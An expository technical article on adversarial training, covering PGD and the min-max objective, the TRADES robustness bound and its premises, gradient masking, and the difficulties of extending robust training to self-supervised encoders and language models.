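# Extending adversarial training from image classifiers to self-supervised and language models

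## Adversarial training, self-supervised learning and language models

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. In ordinary training, an algorithm shows a model many examples and adjusts it until most of its answers are right. In adversarial training, the algorithm first alters each example, within set limits, to increase the model's error as much as possible, and then adjusts the model to get the altered example right. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. Many of today's large models instead start by training on unlabelled data, an approach called self-supervised learning, and many of them process text. The lack of labels and the use of text both make adversarial training harder to apply.

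### An adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

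The pattern looks like noise, but it is computed from the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow and colleagues used only the direction, changing every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raised the loss.

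Goodfellow and colleagues gave a mostly arithmetic explanation of why such small changes to an image can have such a large effect on a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with $n$, even though each value still moves by only $\varepsilon$, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

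Random noise of the same size affects the network's output far less, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. Training on it is also a much weaker defense than training on adversarial examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced that error rate to 17.9%. With random noise, it was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

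### The min-max objective

Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

- $x$ is an input, written as a list of numbers (for an image, its pixel values), and $y$ is its correct label.
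- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts.
- $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of numbers to add to $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the rules allow.
- $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

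The perturbation set of $x$ contains every version $x+\delta$ that the adversary may choose, and the inner maximisation searches it for the version with the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts $\theta$ to make that worst loss small on average. This is a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks, because if the worst loss on an example is small enough, no permitted change to that example can fool the model, including changes that no attacker has thought of yet.

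The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ matters a great deal. For images, it is usually a norm ball, the set of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel value, so the ball contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which allows a larger change concentrated in a few places.

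Either choice assumes that every point inside the ball should still have the label $y$. This is reasonable when $\varepsilon$ is small but fails when it is large. For example, Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an adversary who may change each of them by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can check every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which climbs towards a high loss in small steps:

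1. Start from a random point inside the ball around $x$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project back into the ball. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this only means clipping: any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit.
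5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x^t$ for the image after $t$ rounds:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The procedure increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel with an original value of 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If that pixel starts the procedure at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it remains.

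After the last round, the training algorithm updates the weights on the perturbed image with its original label, just as it would on a clean image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true worst point. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments. Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because every weight update needs several extra gradient computations. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who introduced the TRADES training method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote that it is typically more than ten times slower.

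Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes near the true worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this, the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, because the ball could still contain an isolated point with a much higher loss. Cutting the search short is risky, because with a large $\varepsilon$, networks trained against a single-step attack overfitted to it and showed no resistance to PGD.

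### Natural and robust accuracy

Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model gets wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs for which the model gets at least one member of the perturbation set wrong. Natural accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these errors. Because the perturbation set includes the clean input, robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss damaging perturbations, as the weaker attacks did here.

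### Learning without labels

Everything so far has used the label $y$. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines self-supervised learning as training in which the signal comes from the data itself and not from human annotation. The aim is usually to train an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called its representation, that later tasks can use. Three kinds of target matter for what follows.

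Contrastive learning is the commonest of them in work on robust image encoders. SimCLR, the system that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe, takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two random views of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a shorter vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

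$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. The loss is low when $z_i$ points the same way as $z_j$ and away from the rest. This is cross-entropy again, for a multiple-choice question with $2N-1$ options: which of these came from the same picture?

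The choice of views largely determines what the encoder learns. Patches of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues suspect that when views differ only by cropping, the network matches them by colour and learns little about objects. Distorting the colours as well prevents the network from using this shortcut.

Text offers simpler targets. In masked-word prediction, the algorithm hides some words and the model has to restore them. Given "The ___ bird catches the ___", it should put a high probability on "early" and "worm". *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language encoder of the same name that learned this way from books and the English Wikipedia, with 15% of the positions in each text as targets. The model can use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it.

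In next-token prediction, the model uses only the preceding text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses at each position. Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn this way.

### Fitting the model to a task

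Linear evaluation is a simple way to test how useful a pretrained encoder's representations are for classification. The experimenter discards the projection head, freezes the encoder, and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, using labelled data. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy with this method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matching a standard network trained on the labels from the start. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) still uses this protocol, training the linear classifier for 200 passes over the data.

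Fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights during training on the new task, whereas linear evaluation leaves them unchanged. Devlin and colleagues, for example, added one output layer to BERT for each task and then trained all the parameters together, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. If the encoder was robust, fine-tuning may undo its resistance to perturbation.

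Generative language models can be applied to a new task without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented tasks to GPT-3 as text, typically 10 to 100 worked examples followed by a new case to complete, and left its weights unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

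### From text to vectors

A language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens. One common method is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats. For example, if "t" and "h" merge early, "th" and "e" may merge soon after. Through these repeated merges, frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several.

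Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT. The model uses the index to look up a row in a table of numbers, and that row is the token's embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers. The model then adds a vector for the token's position in the text, and all later computation uses the result.

PGD does not work directly on the tokens of a sentence, because a small step from one token does not land on another. Token indices are arbitrary, so tokens 4,017 and 4,018 may be unrelated, and token 4,017.01 does not exist. We can compute a gradient for a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, but a small step along that gradient gives a vector with fractional entries, which does not represent any token.

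The norm ball also fails to distinguish small changes in meaning from large ones. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, so a ball around a token contains only that token if its radius is below $\sqrt{2}$ and the entire vocabulary otherwise. By this measure, replacing "good" with "bad" is as small a change as replacing it with "great".

Embeddings avoid this problem because they are lists of real numbers. The loss varies smoothly as they change, so PGD applies to them much as it does to pixels. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings in text classifiers for this reason. They also noted the drawback that a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so an attacker who can only type text could never produce it.

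The min-max objective needs a label $y$ and a norm ball, both of which are easy to supply for an image classifier. The inner maximisation raises the loss on the correct label, so conventional attacks cannot be run on unlabelled data, as Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) point out in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Without labels, something else must define what the adversary pushes the model away from. The norm ball is hard to apply to text. A reader who would never notice a shift of 8 in a pixel value will often notice a changed letter or word, as Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) remark in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Language models therefore need another definition of the changes they should withstand. Candidates include lists of permitted word substitutions and balls around embeddings.

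## What TRADES proves and what it assumes

TRADES helps show what adversarial training needs from its labels and its perturbation set, because Zhang and colleagues published it with a theorem that has explicit premises. The method's loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation. The theorem explains why this penalty should reduce the robust error of a two-class classifier.

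### Splitting the robust error

Suppose the two classes have the labels $Y=+1$ and $Y=-1$. The model gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, and its answer is the sign of that score. The answer is right when $f(x)Y>0$, because the score and the label then have the same sign. A score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. Write $B(x)$ for the perturbation set of $x$, which includes $x$ itself. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)=\Pr[f(X)Y\le 0]$$

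is the natural error, and

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\Pr[\text{some }X'\in B(X)\text{ has }f(X')Y\le 0]$$

is the robust error.

Now sort the inputs by how the model does on the clean version. If it gets the clean input wrong, the input always adds to the robust error, because $X$ is a member of its own perturbation set. The share of such inputs is the natural error. If the model gets the clean input right, the input adds to the robust error only when some perturbed version fools the model. The share of these inputs is the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

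$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

For example, if a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images, and a permitted change can make it misclassify 30 of the other 90, its natural error is 10%, its boundary error is 30%, and its robust error is 40%.

The name "boundary error" refers to the decision boundary, the set of inputs with a score of zero. When the classifier is right on the clean input $X$, $f(X)$ has the same sign as $Y$, so a perturbation that makes $f(X')Y\le 0$ also makes $f(X')f(X)\le 0$, which means that $X'$ has reached or crossed the boundary.

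### An example in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which no classifier can make both errors small. The input is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The label alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ on successive intervals of width $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are labeled $-1$, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are labeled $+1$, and so on. The adversary may move the input by up to $\varepsilon$.

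The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, follows the intervals exactly and makes no mistakes on clean inputs. But the adversary can push practically any input into a neighbouring interval, for example from 0.13 to 0.09, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A constant classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong on half of the clean inputs, but no perturbation changes its answer, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is only 1/2.

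In this example, the adversary can move an input to a place where a different answer is correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that perturbations in practice are meant to be too small for a person to notice. They argue that an accurate and robust classifier must therefore exist, because people can classify the perturbed inputs correctly. They attribute the trade-off to limited training data. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial training raised natural error by less as the training set grew.

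Their explanation is that extra data can increase a model's error even when the labels are correct. Suppose the true output is the first of three input numbers, and a linear model is trained on one example, $(0,0,1)$ with output 0. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0,0,0)$. If we add the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct output, 1, the smallest weights that fit both are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the second has moved away from its correct value of 0. If the second number has more than three times the variance of the first (and the two are uncorrelated, with mean zero), the average squared error goes up. Enough further examples would remove the problem.

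The premise that people are robust holds for most images but not all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study of how people classify CIFAR-10 images after an attack has changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The toy example therefore exaggerates a conflict that does occur in real data.

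### A smooth substitute for counting mistakes

Training cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly. It changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and minimising it is NP-hard in general, even without an adversary. Training usually minimises the average of a surrogate loss $\phi(f(X)Y)$ instead, written $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$.

A surrogate is useful only if making it small also makes mistakes rare. The condition for this is classification calibration. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an input has the label $+1$. If the model gives that input the score $\alpha$, the expected loss is

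$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value of $C_\eta$ over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign (that of the less likely label). The loss is calibrated if $H^-(\eta)>H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta\ne\tfrac12$, so that a score with the wrong sign always gives a higher $C_\eta$ than the best score.

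For the hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha)=\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$, and an input with $\eta=0.8$, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of $0.8\times 0+0.2\times 2=0.4$. The best score that is not positive is 0, with an expected loss of 1. A wrong answer on this input therefore adds at least 0.6 to the expected loss.

The function $\psi$ records this extra cost for every degree of certainty about the label. With $\theta=|2\eta-1|$, which is 0.6 in the example, $\psi(\theta)$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds $H^--H$. It starts at $\psi(0)=0$. If the loss is calibrated, it rises from there without a flat stretch, so it has an inverse, $\psi^{-1}$. These are the examples that Zhang and colleagues list:

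| Name of the loss | Formula, $\phi(\alpha)$ | Extra cost, $\psi(\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac12(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)+\tfrac12(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta)$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ |
| Sigmoid | $1-\tanh(\alpha)$ | $\theta$ |
| Hinge | $\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$ | $\theta$ |

### The upper bound and its proof

Let $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ be the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach, and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ the lowest average surrogate loss. Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues gives an upper limit on the robust error in excess of $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$:

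$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{X'\in B(X)}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The bound holds for every data distribution, every measurable score function $f$ and every $\lambda>0$, provided that $\phi$ is calibrated and nonnegative, with $\phi(0)\ge 1$. The last term of the bound is the consistency term. The proof has four steps.

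1. **Split the error.** By the identity above, the left-hand side equals $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ plus the boundary error. This step needs a label $Y$ that stays the same across the whole perturbation set.

2. **Bound the excess natural error.** A wrong-signed score on an input adds $|2\eta-1|$ to the natural error: with $\eta=0.8$, the model errs 80% of the time instead of 20%. Because $\psi$ is convex and $\psi(0)=0$, applying it to the total excess gives at most the average of $\psi(|2\eta(X)-1|)$ over the wrong-signed inputs, with the other inputs contributing zero. By the definition of $\psi$, this average is no more than the extra surrogate loss, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$. Applying $\psi^{-1}$ to both sides gives the first term of the bound. This is where calibration comes in, since without it $\psi$ would have no inverse. Bartlett, Jordan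 and McAuliffe proved this inequality in 2006.

3. **Remove the label from the boundary error.** The boundary error counts inputs that the model gets right when clean and whose score can reach or cross zero. Dropping the first requirement can only increase the count. What remains is the probability that some $X'$ in $B(X)$ has $f(X')f(X)\le 0$, and $Y$ no longer appears in it.

4. **Replace the count with the loss.** If such an $X'$ exists, then $f(X')f(X)/\lambda$ is zero or negative, and $\phi$ is at least 1 there. If none exists, $\phi$ is still at least 0. The maximum of $\phi$ over the perturbation set is therefore never less than the count, and averaging over inputs gives the second term. This step uses the true maximum.

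Step 4 needs $\phi(\alpha)\ge 1$ for every $\alpha\le 0$, but the theorem assumes only $\phi(0)\ge 1$. All four losses in the table satisfy the stronger condition because they fall as $\alpha$ rises.

The consistency term contains no label, so it also applies to unlabelled data. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of $B(x)$, so $B(x)$ could be a finite set of sentences instead of a norm ball.

### How tight the bound is

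Theorem 3.2 shows that nobody can improve the bound for all cases at once. Write $T$ for the consistency term, and suppose that $\phi$ also falls to zero as its argument grows. Then for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\xi>0$, however small, there are a distribution, a score function and a $\lambda$ for which $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}=\theta$ and

$$\psi(\theta-T)\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\;\le\;\psi(\theta-T)+\xi.$$

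The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one means the surrogate loss comes within $\xi$ of the smallest value Theorem 3.1 allows.

The proof builds a distribution on two points and a score function that is negative everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary and therefore no boundary error, so all of its excess error is natural error. A small enough $\lambda$ brings $T$ close to zero. The theorem thus shows that the first term of the bound can be exact, but it gives little information about how closely the consistency term matches the boundary error of a network whose decision boundary is near the data.

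The bound can be loose in particular cases. For the constant classifier in the interval example, with the hinge loss, a score of 1 everywhere and $\lambda=1$, the bound is 1 and the actual robust error is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues also measured the bound and the robust error on a real task, telling the digits 1 and 3 apart in MNIST. The bound exceeded the robust error by only 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error itself was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large.

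### The training objective

$\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ do not depend on the model, so training can ignore them. Zhang and colleagues also leave out $\psi^{-1}$ and minimise

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi(f(X)Y)+\max_{X'\in B(X)}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Increasing $\lambda$ shifts the balance from robustness towards accuracy. In the interval example with the hinge loss and $\lambda=1$, the constant classifier can reach an objective value of 1, while a classifier that follows the intervals with scores of $+c$ and $-c$ cannot get below 1.75. With $\lambda=4$, the constant classifier's lowest value is 1.5, and the interval-following classifier does better at 1.25.

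For more than two classes, $f(X)$ becomes a list of probabilities and cross-entropy, written $\mathcal{L}$, takes the place of $\phi$:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{X'\in B(X)}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))\Big\}.$$

Later papers often write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$. Many also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another that is zero when they match. One round of training goes as follows:

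1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the model's probabilities $f(x)$ for each.
2. Create a starting point $x'$ for each image by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Run $K$ steps of PGD from $x'$, with $\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))$ as the loss to increase.
4. Update the weights to reduce the batch average of $\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))/\lambda$.

The noise in step 2 is essential because a search that started at $x'=x$ would never move. The two outputs are identical there, so the loss between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Mądry-style training avoids this problem because it measures the loss against the label, and the gradient of that loss at a clean image is generally not zero.

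Suppose a model gives a clean picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the search finds a perturbed version with 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary loss on the clean picture is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$. The KL divergence between the two outputs is about 0.23, and with $1/\lambda=6$ it adds 1.36 to the loss. Training then changes the weights mainly to reduce the difference between the two outputs, although the model answers "cat" both times.

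### Where the proof stops

The theorem covers binary classification with exact averages over the data distribution. Zhang and colleagues left finite training sets for later work, and they call the practical algorithm heuristic.

Leaving out $\psi^{-1}$ changes nothing for the hinge or sigmoid loss, since $\psi(\theta)=\theta$ for both. It matters for the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, where an excess surrogate loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess natural error is at most about 0.12. TRADES relies on tuning $\lambda$ to make up for this.

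TRADES does not prove a bound for its multi-class objective. Cross-entropy is calibrated for several classes, meaning that the model with the lowest expected loss also makes the fewest mistakes, but that covers only step 2 of the proof. Step 4 needs a penalty of at least 1 whenever the predicted class changes, which the KL penalty does not guarantee. If the probabilities shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the predicted class changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

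The inner maximisation is also approximate. PGD may not reach the true maximum, so a low training loss does not certify that the model is robust, even with two classes and a suitable $\phi$.

### The 2019 results

The evidence that TRADES works on real images is experimental. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with $1/\lambda=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.031$, which is about 8/255. It reached a natural accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% against 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% and 47.04% in the same test, so TRADES was 9.6 points higher in robust accuracy but 2.4 points lower in natural accuracy. With $1/\lambda=1$, TRADES was higher in both, at 88.64% natural and 49.14% robust accuracy. Increasing the attack on the $1/\lambda=6$ network to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%.

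The same tests included an older method that penalises changes in the output under random noise. It scored 94.64% on clean images but 0.15% under attack. A consistency penalty evidently does little against attacks unless the training searches for damaging perturbations.

On MNIST, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for Mądry-style training. An entry based on TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

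A sweep over $\lambda$, using a smaller network (ResNet-18), shows the trade-off on CIFAR-10:

| $1/\lambda$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off between robust and natural accuracy gets worse as the weight on the robustness term increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers natural accuracy by 5. On MNIST, natural accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

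### Overstated robustness

All of these robust accuracies are upper limits, and TRADES can make such limits misleading. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed between runs. They tested each network with ten steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which, Square Attack, does not use gradients.

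One network had 24.4% accuracy against PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another had 28.7% against PGD but 10.4% against AutoAttack, and Square Attack alone cut its accuracy to 12.2%. Anyone who relied on PGD would have chosen the second network, though it was only about half as robust against AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to gradient masking, in which the loss becomes so jagged around the data that following its gradients no longer leads to the damaging perturbations, even though they still exist. They suspect that the consistency term causes the masking. The search for perturbations increases the difference between the clean and perturbed outputs, while the weight updates reduce it. Training can therefore lower the measured difference by making the search fail.

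How often this happens depends on the settings. With a batch size of 256 on CIFAR-100, it affected all ten runs at $\beta=1$, seven of ten at $\beta=3$ and none at $\beta=6$. On CIFAR-10 it affected one of six runs at $\beta=1$ and none at 3 or 6. The main 2019 result used CIFAR-10 and $\beta=6$, so these runs give no particular reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues also attacked their network with perturbations computed on other networks, which masking does not stop. The network was more accurate under these attacks than under direct attack. Still, a new use of the consistency term, with different data or a lower weight, needs testing with an attack that does not depend on the model's gradients.

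### TRADES in recent comparisons

TRADES remains a standard baseline. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, uses it as one of three representative training methods. But its lead over Mądry-style training has almost disappeared. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with several methods:

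| Method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry-style training | 83.00% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 84.94% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.21% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, $\beta=9$ | 82.40% | 49.88% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 82.62% | 51.07% |

The last method perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared TRADES with ten-step Mądry-style training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four network designs. The two methods' accuracies under AutoAttack never differed by more than 0.6 points, and each method was sometimes ahead. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had lower natural accuracy with all four designs. It also needed about three times as much memory. AutoAttack's greater strength does not explain why TRADES lost its lead, because the two methods were about equally close under PGD.

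Data and scale have made a larger difference. Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss with $\beta=5$ and 300 million synthetic images, and reached 74% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their result shows that the TRADES objective still works in a very large training run, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

### The premises

The theorem and the algorithm together depend on five premises:

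1. **A label.** The robust error compares the answer on every perturbed input with $Y$, and so does the ordinary loss on the clean input. Only the consistency term works without $Y$.
2. **A fixed set of classes.** The boundary error counts changed answers, which requires a list of possible answers and a boundary between them. An encoder outputs a vector, which can change by any amount without crossing a boundary.
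3. **A perturbation set that keeps the label.** If some member of $B(x)$ truly belongs to another class, a model that recognises this has made an error according to the definition.
4. **A calibrated loss.** Calibration connects a low surrogate loss to a low natural error. The consistency term also needs a penalty of at least 1 whenever the answer changes.
5. **A solvable inner maximisation.** The bound uses the true maximum over the perturbation set. PGD approximates it for images but does not work directly on the tokens of a text.

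## Training for consistency without labels

Two research groups give different, partly correct accounts of whether TRADES needs labels. Its consistency term contains no label, so unlabelled data can improve the estimate of that term, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Kim and colleagues, who train image encoders without labels, write that TRADES needs a class label to generate its attacks.

The search for a damaging perturbation uses the classifier's clean output $f(x)$ instead of a label, so it can run on unlabelled images. However, $f(x)$ would be arbitrary if the first term of the loss had not trained the classifier on labelled examples. TRADES can therefore use unlabelled images, but it still needs labelled ones.

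### Virtual adversarial training

Measuring the damage against the model's own prediction is an older idea than TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it as a way to learn from unlabelled data, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, tested it more widely. The name refers to "virtual" labels: the model's current prediction takes the place of the label that nobody has supplied. For any input $x$, the penalty is

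$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x+r)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities and $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant. The update therefore moves the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, and never the clean one towards the perturbed one. The full loss is the ordinary loss on the labelled inputs plus the average penalty over all inputs.

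Miyato and colleagues showed the effect on points in a plane, 8 of them labelled and 1,000 unlabelled. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through clusters of points, where the penalty was high because moving a point slightly could change its predicted label. Training pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the model gave the unlabelled points in each cluster the same label as the labelled ones. This helps only if points in the same cluster belong to the same class.

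The formula is almost the consistency term of TRADES, but the purpose is different. Virtual adversarial training aims at a lower natural error, and a rough search is enough for that. The KL divergence is zero at $r=0$ and so is its gradient, so for small $r$ it is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging direction is then the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. The algorithm approximates it as follows:

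1. Pick a random direction $d$.
2. Move a tiny distance along $d$ and compute the gradient of the divergence there, which is roughly proportional to $Hd$. Multiplying by $H$ stretches $d$ most along the eigenvector that we want.
3. Scale the result to length $\varepsilon$ and use it as the perturbation.

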